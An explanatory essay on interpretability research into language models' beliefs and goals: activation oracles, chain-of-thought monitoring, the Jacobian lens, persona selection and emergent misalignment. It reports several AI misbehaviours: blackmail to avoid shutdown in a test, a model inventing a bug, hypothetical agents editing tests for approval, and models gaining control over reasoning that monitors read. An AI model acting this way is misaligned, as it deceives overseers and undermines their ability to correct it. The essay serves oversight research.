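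*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Oracles based on the Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a task that involved detecting when a model was deferring to its user, the original oracle was right exactly half the time, but ranking the cases by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The ranking therefore gave useful information about which cases were more likely to involve deference, much as an NLA may show that suspicion has increased without showing how strong it is.

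Better training questions also helped. Bauer and colleagues had a language model write questions about the next part of another model's reasoning, chosen so that the text so far wouldn't give away the answers. Oracles trained on these questions were more specific and performed better overall, though they still frequently gave made-up answers. One simple precaution is to ask the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. When the oracle had to name a secret word that a model was hinting at, it was right 46.6% of the time. At least eight of the ten answers agreed for 19.4% of the questions, and the oracle was right on 94.3% of those. This check wouldn't catch the arithmetic errors, because an oracle that always outputs "12" would pass it.

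### Tracing an answer back to concepts

When an oracle gives a strange answer, nobody can see which part of the activation led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, Transluce, 2025) describes a system that allows a partial check. An encoder reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and, at each token, selects 16 concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, also a language model, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to suggest a particular answer.

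The researchers trained the two parts together on web text. The encoder summarised Llama's activations for one stretch of a passage, and the decoder used the summary to predict the words that followed. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its users, such as whether they were married. The labels came from conversations in which Llama's answers consistently reflected one assumption, and such consistency is a reasonable working test of a belief.

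Because the decoder depends on so few concepts, a researcher can check which ones led to an answer. When Llama refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically to protect the user, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active during these refusals. That makes the decoder's explanation worth investigating, but the concepts may have been active because the topic raised legal issues, without causing the refusal.

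The check is also limited by how accurately another language model labeled the concepts. In one example, Llama had been told of a user's "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These labels don't describe a belief about the user's sex, though someone might guess from them that the user was male.

A decoder may predict Llama's behaviour from information that Llama never uses. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) suggests addressing this more directly by training an explainer to predict what happens when researchers intervene on a model. To do well, the explainer would have to learn which internal states change the model's behaviour, as well as which ones accompany it.

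## What a model can report about its own states

Researchers use probes, circuit graphs and verbalizers to study a model from the outside. A language model can also write about itself, so it might be able to supply part of the account. Its answers are whole sentences that name attitudes, as in "I think this test is out of date". But such a sentence is evidence about the model's states only if it depends on them, and a model trained on human writing could produce it regardless of its states.

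### Written reasoning

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it gives the considerations that led to the answer. A common way to test this is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert an error into it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the steps it wrote. Another check is circuit tracing, which showed Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a user's suggested answer while its written steps looked like a genuine calculation.

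An overseer often doesn't need a fully faithful chain of thought, because one that omits some reasons may still reveal that an agent is about to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that thought for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended more investment in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' decisions could easily weaken it.

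By late 2026, written reasoning was becoming a weaker source of evidence, as models left more of their reasoning unwritten. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this from tests run before models were released. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum writer draganover (2026) collected further evidence for OpenAI's finding that better text prediction contributes to the change. If that finding is right, ordinary progress in training weakens this source of evidence, even if no developer wants it to.

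A model might also learn to control what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' lack of this control as a safeguard. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control.

Developers may be able to recover some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in three models whose chains had become less informative. The method doesn't train against a monitor, so it doesn't directly reward the model for learning to fool one. However, a reader can sometimes predict an output perfectly from a chain that misstates the reason for it. If a hiring model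 writes "she has more relevant experience, so I recommend her", a reader can tell what the recommendation will be, even if the model really based it on race.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Self-reports are hard to check because nobody knows independently what state the model is in. Introspection experiments avoid this by creating the state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations, told the model that somebody might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. At the layer and injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported a thought when Lindsey hadn't planted one.

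The low false-alarm rate matters as much as the successes, since a model that always claimed to notice something would never miss a planted concept. It also matters that the model reported noticing something before it wrote anything about the concept. Otherwise it could have written about the ocean, for example, and inferred from its own text that someone had planted *ocean*.

A 20% success rate shows that some self-reports depend on internal states, but it is far too low for an overseer to be reassured by a model's denial. It also raises the question of which states a model can report.

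### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reportable states directly. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

Suppose we change the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that token and, through attention, at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the result moves for a small change in each number at the start. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, averaged these matrices over token positions and a thousand prompts:

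$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\,t,\,u}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $p$ runs over the prompts, $t$ is the token where the change is made, and $u$ is that token or any later one.

The method depends mainly on averaging over many prompts. Strengthening the model's representation of France might make "Paris" more likely on a prompt that asks for a capital city, and "euro" more likely on a prompt about money. These prompt-specific effects should mostly average out, leaving a general disposition to say "France".

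To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own final step, which turns a residual stream into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix of output weights and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words. When Claude Opus 4.5 read "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the list at the last token gave 21 in first place, then 42 some layers later, and finally the answer, 49. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "ERROR" appears when Claude reads code containing a bug that nobody has pointed out.

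This description is much less informative than the paragraph a natural language autoencoder writes, but it takes little compute to produce and doesn't involve a second language model that could add unsupported details.

Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activations that can be built by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any layer.

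### Swapping the words a model has in mind

To find out whether the model uses these representations, the researchers exchange one for another. Take the lens vectors for a source word and a target word, $v_s$ and $v_t$, as the columns of a matrix $V$. The coordinates $c = V^{\dagger} h$ measure how much of each vector the activation contains ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$). The swap is

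$$h \rightarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. Everything in the activation that is perpendicular to both vectors stays as it was.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and swapping it with "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". This result is expected, because the method picks out vectors that affect what the model says. A better test takes a concept vector found by other means and splits it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

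Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the planted-thought experiment. They started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, so the test measures whether a model can name a planted concept, not whether it notices one. With nothing planted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which ranked high in the lens while the model was still reading the question. When the researchers planted the vector for "lightning" in the question, the model named lightning, and it correctly named most of the concepts they tried. The planted vector didn't make the model say "lightning" earlier in its answer, so it wasn't simply making the model say the word. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content between tokens, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

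The same representations carry steps of reasoning that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. Swapping the "spider" representation for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unwritten step produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

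The model seems to work out the animal first and then use it to reach the answer. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the *spider* vector already contained some "8" and the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same layers.

One representation can also serve several purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a wider set of 192 trials, swaps succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They mostly failed where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, and they worked badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

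### What survives when researchers suppress them

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, because removing those would have blocked its answers as well as its reasoning.

With its J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. On questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, its accuracy fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. On school maths problems, suppression did much less damage when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results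 in the text instead. A model that writes out less of its reasoning should therefore depend more on its J-space, which gives overseers a reason to read the J-space.

Two further experiments show that a model can use information without relying on the J-space. In one, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". In the other, it read text broken into lines of roughly equal length, and they changed any line length in the forties to one in the sixties.

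| Task | Was the information in the lens? | Did the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes, to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No, it went on in Spanish |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes, from 46 to 65 |
| Break a new line at the right place | No | No |

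A model has to represent that a passage is in Spanish to continue it in Spanish, and it has to track line length to break lines correctly. In these tasks, the model evidently did both with representations outside the J-space. The comparison covers only eight passages for language and eleven for line length, but the effects were nearly all-or-nothing.

### A workspace, or something like one

Gurnee and colleagues took their idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. People can report what is in the workspace and reason with it. Here the theory matters only as a claim about how a system handles information.

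Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a leading version of global workspace theory, see a close match between the theory and the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* points to the J-space's limited capacity, broad connections and role in flexible reasoning. It also lists differences. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The J-space's 25 active vectors also seemed like a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. Later tests narrowed this gap by showing that many of the 25 were facets of one idea. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the lens at once.

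Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests borrowed from research on people, including one of whether a system can link two items across a delay. Following their suggestion, Lindsey gave Claude sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

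Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness are less sure that "workspace" is the right word. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they point out that global workspace theory describes a workspace that coordinates separate modules. A language model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits, in which case it is unclear what broadcasting to the whole system would mean. This objection does not challenge the results of the swaps. For an account of beliefs and goals, the fact that some representations are available for many uses matters more than whether the arrangement counts as a workspace.

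Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, contributed a technical review to the same commentary. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory. His explanation is that a model looks up facts before determining which ones it will need. When it reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it retrieves *basketball* along with much else. Many later circuits may use that fact, so it is efficient to store it along one consistent direction. One possible use is to say the word, so the direction tends to line up with the output "basketball".

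Nanda thinks the lens only approximates this memory. He expects it to miss important things, to produce many false positives, and to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He also looked for simpler explanations of the swaps. One is that the model may have a general direction for Frenchness and reach "Paris" by adding *capital city* to it, without first identifying the country. The difference in timing between the two kinds of swap is evidence against this in Claude. But on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer worked about equally well.

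### Words without attitudes

The lens can only show concepts that can be expressed as a single token. "Prompt injection" (text planted to hijack an AI system) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put them together. Many models split numbers into digits, so a number like twenty-two may have no vector of its own. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. This may be because nothing reportable exists there yet, or because those layers are too far from the output for an averaged linear map to work. Even in later layers, some of the token lists make no sense.

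Even with a better vocabulary, the lens would still return only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be present together without the lens showing how the model has combined them. The list doesn't show attitudes either. In one case, "fake" appeared in the lens as Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results. In another, it appeared as Opus 4.6 decided to invent a bug after failing to find the one it was asked for. The word went with a judgement about someone else's text in the first case and with the model's own plan in the second, and the researchers could tell them apart only by reading the transcripts.

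A word may even stand for something the model is trying not to do. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying out a sentence, the concept still appeared in the lens more often than when it wasn't mentioned. In another experiment, Claude read a passage about croissants and the Louvre and had to name either the country the passage suggested or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report that removing the *France* vector from early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. So the same word at the same layer can also help the model avoid saying that word.

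An overseer could badly misread the lens's list of words in the blackmail test, which gives a model the chance to threaten someone who plans to shut it down. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the list included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The words might reflect an option it considered and rejected, or just its understanding of the kind of story it was in.

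Interventions can supply some of the information the list lacks. In this test, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and similar vectors, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. The representation had functioned like a belief that the scenario was staged, holding back blackmail that the model sometimes attempted when the situation seemed real. The model still refused in most runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test.

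Strength of belief is missing as well. A word's rank reflects how strongly an activation disposes the model to say it, and a model can be strongly disposed to mention a possibility it considers unlikely. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the limits of what it knows. Such a test would help a great deal with measuring credence.

### Goals that act outside the reportable part

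The line-breaking result is a small example of a purpose that self-report could miss. Sonnet ends its lines at whatever width the text already has, so it is pursuing an outcome, at least in a minimal sense. But the relevant number doesn't appear in the lens as it does this, and changing the number there makes no difference. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could work the same way if training had reinforced it often enough to become automatic.

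A coding agent might earn approval thousands of times in training by editing failing tests. At first it may need to reason that an edited test will pass and that a passing test will bring approval. Eventually it might go straight from a failing test to an edit. A supervisor who read its chain of thought and its lens output would then find no trace of the aim of winning approval. The agent could also deny having that aim without lying, if the process that answers questions had no access to the one that edits tests.

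Asking the agent can change the evidence too. Line lengths were absent from Sonnet's J-space while it was breaking lines, but entered it when a question called for them. If the coding agent says, when asked, that it edited the test to win approval, it may have retrieved a real cause that was not reportable before, or it may have worked out a plausible explanation on the spot. Dehaene and Naccache point to well-documented cases in which people also invent explanations for their own choices. They add that a language model's description of how it does a sum has little to do with how it got the result.

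The suppression experiments offer some reassurance. Sonnet could hardly complete two unspoken steps of reasoning without its J-space, so a new plan with many steps would probably have to pass through either the J-space or the written text. A fixed habit is easier to hide, but it should also be less adaptable. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the lens, and their main experiments used Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

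Developers could check how far an aim depends on the reportable part. They could remove the lens vectors for words such as "approve", "pass" and "reward" while the agent works, and compare the effect with that of removing equally active but unrelated words. If the agent stopped editing tests, they could reasonably use the lens to watch for this aim. If it kept editing them, the aim might run outside the J-space or depend on words the developers hadn't thought to remove. They would then have to look for it in the agent's behaviour and in the rest of the network.

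## Whether beliefs and goals belong to the model or to the character it plays

It is hard to tell what holds a belief or goal in a language model, because one network can write as a helpful assistant, a villain or a confused user. To write each character well, the network has to track what that character believes and wants. Even if the coding agent isn't just attributing to the user the belief that the discount test is out of date, that belief may belong only to the assistant character, or the network may rely on it whichever character it is writing as.

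Attributing a belief to the model leads to different predictions than attributing it to the character. A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, but if the user asks for a program that calculates flight distances, the model may well write one that treats the Earth as a globe. An overseer who had recorded only that the model believes the Earth is flat would not have predicted this.

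### Candidates for the bearer

One answer is that the network only simulates characters and has no beliefs or goals itself. Shanahan, who developed an influential version of this view, adds that a model can play a distribution of characters at once. This complicates measuring credence. Suppose a network gives a weight of 0.7 to a character whose credence in a claim is 0.95, and 0.3 to one whose credence is 0.1. A probe that measured the average would read 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.695, which is neither character's credence.

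Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel. This would explain some odd behaviour. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might say this, but Anthropic had no reason to train a model to say it. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. A goal that a model states may therefore come from fiction about AI.

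The network may also have attitudes of its own beneath the character. People who take this idea seriously often picture the network as a shoggoth, an alien monster, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues doubt the strong version of this idea because trained models show few signs of their own aims outside conversations. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. But networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so a network can acquire goal-directed behaviour without a character to imitate. Goldstein and Levinstein answer several sceptical arguments against applying everyday psychology to language models, but they still call the data indecisive.

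Others doubt that a model's beliefs belong to any single thing. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified self and that's not a bug* reports that Anthropic found Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Anthropic's Josh Batson compares asking what a model really thinks to asking what a book really thinks when one page praises pizza and another praises pasta. People's beliefs can be fragmented too, and *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) discusses cases in which someone has information that can guide some kinds of behaviour but not others. So fragmentation doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, but it does mean a log should record which kinds of behaviour each belief can guide.

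Philosophers also disagree about how what a user talks to relates to the machines involved. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy spread over several machines, and a single thread of conversation, which he favours. Keeling and Street (2026) describe an objection by Jonathan Birch, who holds that characters are projections in the user's mind, partly because several copies of a network may contribute to one conversation. An overseer can probably leave this dispute open, because the text of the conversation carries over from one machine to the next, along with any aims that depend on it.

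### A direction for the Assistant

If training selects one character from many, the selection should leave a trace in the activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one in three open models. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. For each role that the model took on often enough, they averaged the activations over those answers, then compared the results with the model's default behaviour:

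$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r=1}^{N} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_r$ is the average activation for role $r$, $N$ is the number of roles, and $v$ is the Assistant Axis. The axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, roles such as consultant and reviewer are towards one end of that direction, and more fantastical characters are towards the other.

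Steering confirmed that the axis affects which character the model plays. When prompted to play an economist, Qwen 3 32B correctly said that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made all three models much less likely to comply with prompts that assign them a harmful character.

Something like the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered two *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, towards the Assistant. The models then more often described their job as a supportive one, such as therapist or consultant. This supports the idea that developers build the Assistant partly out of helpful human characters.

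The axis shows how far a model is from the Assistant, but not which character it has become. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, yet the model gives harmful answers more often as the demon. Directions for particular traits help a little. Marks and colleagues describe research that found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and changed a model's behaviour by steering along them. But a trait is much less specific than a goal, so an overseer who sees a high reading for "evil" still doesn't know what the character wants.

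### When narrow training changes the character

In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. For example, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world.

Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about what sort of character would write such code. If training works roughly like updating on evidence, then after the model learns to give answer $y$ to request $x$, the weight of each character $c$ becomes

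$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Suppose a network starts with a weight of 0.99 on a careful assistant and 0.01 on a saboteur (these numbers are invented). The assistant writes insecure code 10% of the time and the saboteur 90%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the saboteur by nine, so three of them raise its weight to 0.88. If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, and the saboteur's weight would stay at 0.01. Developers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training is only this kind of updating, partly because trained models also acquire some new features.

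Researchers have found evidence for this explanation inside models. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. According to Marks and colleagues, steering with this feature increased or reduced the misbehaviour, and the feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and could make misaligned models behave almost normally. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

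These results make it risky to infer a model's goals only from the behaviour rewarded in training. A coding agent that is rewarded for editing correct tests might learn only that habit, or it might become more like a programmer who cheats and acquire other aims that such a programmer would have. Developers would have to look for those aims in tasks unrelated to testing.

"Wants to harm people" would still be too simple a description of an emergently misaligned model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied three such models, which gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions between 6% and 13% of the time. A mixture of characters would explain this pattern better than a single settled goal.

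### What role-play leaves unchanged

Sturgeon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that plays a character comes to share its beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One of the accepted statements was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves.

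Researchers used truth probes to test whether the accepted falsehoods moved towards the truths, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also wrote the claims into the model's own replies, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claims. The table compares two ways of training a character with emergent misalignment.

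| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lightly trained model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the role. It wasn't just giving in to any challenge, because 65% of the time it defended truths that the character would have accepted. Deeper training, which taught the model a written account of the character's outlook, changed how the model spoke and also made it more likely to deny modern facts that the character could not have known.

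The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it concerns different claims. Its probe result comes from the statements that shifted most, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Still, Sturgeon and colleagues found larger effects from emergent misalignment than from character training with the same amount of data. They suggest that role-play selects a character, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's picture of the world. This seems hard to square with the persona selection model, which attributes both to the choice of character. The two views could be reconciled if the Assistant only performs a part during role-play, but emergent misalignment changes the Assistant itself.

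The probes may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds, and they are applied to statements in the user's message, not to the model's own answers. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on what models said. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as flat-earther or medieval physician. They then placed both answers after the same role prompt, so that the prompt couldn't help a probe distinguish them.

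Several earlier probes failed badly on this test. One of them reads a model's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?" On Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC fell from 0.90 with the original prompts to 0.33 with the shared ones, so it tended to rank the character's falsehoods above the truth. The researchers' own probe, which they designed to avoid such confusions, scored 0.98 with both sets of prompts. The activations therefore contain information about what the ordinary assistant would say, even during role-play. But researchers had to train a probe to extract this information, and the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses it or that it represents the network's own view.

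### How the workspace acquires a point of view

A network could have a viewpoint before developers train it as an assistant, or acquire one through that training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the assistant Anthropic made from it. They used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say.

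In one example, a user writes that they have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain is gone. While the trained model was still reading about the pain, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for this dose, but "safe" for a normal one. The base model's list contained words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. The trained model had begun to assess the danger, as the Assistant would, before the user's message ended. Similarly, when messages mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy appeared earlier and more strongly in the trained model than in the base model. A state found on the user's words may therefore belong to the Assistant, so an overseer can't tell whose state it is just by checking whose turn it is.

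Another experiment separated the Assistant's preferences from other people's. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer with the option it had ranked lower. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they made the model state a false fact or give the wrong preference for somebody else, such as saying that a campaigner against high living costs would choose more expensive food. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had ranked lower, so a reader would have seen no objection in the answer.

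The trained model also seems to keep track of when it is playing a part. When it played one of 40 characters, "fictional" or "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn. Neither word was prominent when it answered as Claude, and neither was ever prominent in the base model. The Assistant seems to persist while the model plays a role, and to mark what it is about to say as a performance.

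The base model has a workspace too, but Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that it favours one character's viewpoint. This is some evidence against the idea that a network has its own hidden perspective from the start, but the lens could miss aims that act outside the workspace.

After training, the Assistant's preferences can affect text written in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user assigns a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and cut the message off just before the result. Sonnet continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, and across 50 versions it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, the Assistant's traits may carry over to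 other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment can settle which explanation is right.

### A test across roles, languages and stakes

Sturgeon and colleagues changed the model's role, but a careful investigator should also change the language and the stakes. Suppose a model, in its ordinary assistant role, consistently believes that a certain programming function rounds 2.5 up to 3, when it returns 2. Because this belief is false, the investigator can tell whether a probe follows the belief or the truth.

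The investigator could ask the model to play a beginner, who might share the mistake, and the programmer who wrote the function, who should not. They could repeat each conversation in English and Hindi, and request code for either a practice exercise or a company's payroll. In every combination, they would record the model's statements about the function, a probe's reading and the assumptions built into the code. They would also steer the state the probe found and check whether the code changes.

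| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The programmer character states the right answer, but the probe and the code still show the mistake | The character and the network differ |
| The statement, the probe and the code are all correct for the programmer character | The mistake belongs to the Assistant |
| All three show the mistake in every role | The network itself probably lacks the right answer |
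| The mistake appears in English but not in Hindi | The belief is fragmented by language |
| The code is more cautious for the payroll, but the probe reading stays the same | The belief is stable, and the model is taking fewer risks |

The third row draws on Marks and colleagues' comparison with fiction. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know that the claim is false. If even the expert characters make the error, it is more likely to be the author's.

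The main danger is that the probe can stop working when the setting changes, which an investigator could mistake for a change of belief. The investigator should therefore first check the probe on simple, undisputed facts in every role and language. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain sentences still worked in a late layer of Llama when the sentences appeared in a chat, but did no better than chance in some middle layers. Emergent misalignment also changed the truth direction considerably, so they had to train new probes for the misaligned models.

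### Adding a bearer and a context to every entry

"The agent" is too vague a name for the bearer of a belief or goal. A better entry might read: "The discount test is out of date. Credence 0.9. Bearer: the Assistant. Context: English coding tasks, low stakes." If the evidence can't show whether the belief or goal belongs to the Assistant or the network, the entry should note that uncertainty.

An overseer would also need to know how likely each character is to appear. If $x$ is the context and $a$ an action, then

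$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid c, x)$$

Suppose the coding agent acts as a careful assistant 98% of the time and as a cheat 2% of the time. The assistant wrongly edits 1% of failing tests, and the cheat wrongly edits 90%. Overall, the agent wrongly edits 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 2.8% of failing tests, and the cheat accounts for nearly two thirds of those edits. If a long, frustrating session raised the cheat's share to 20%, the total would rise to 18.8% without any change in either character's goals, and even a perfect description of the assistant would not predict the increase.

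The account therefore needs a theory of what moves a model between characters. Lu and colleagues made a start by having other models play users in long conversations. The three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So the character seems to depend heavily on what the user has just said, although that message also reflects the earlier conversation.

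Drift also made harmful behaviour more likely, and preventing it helped. Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for how far an activation $h$ extends along the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The method raises any activation below the minimum $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the rest unchanged. This cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a bad character by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. A complete theory would have to predict such shifts, including those caused by further training.

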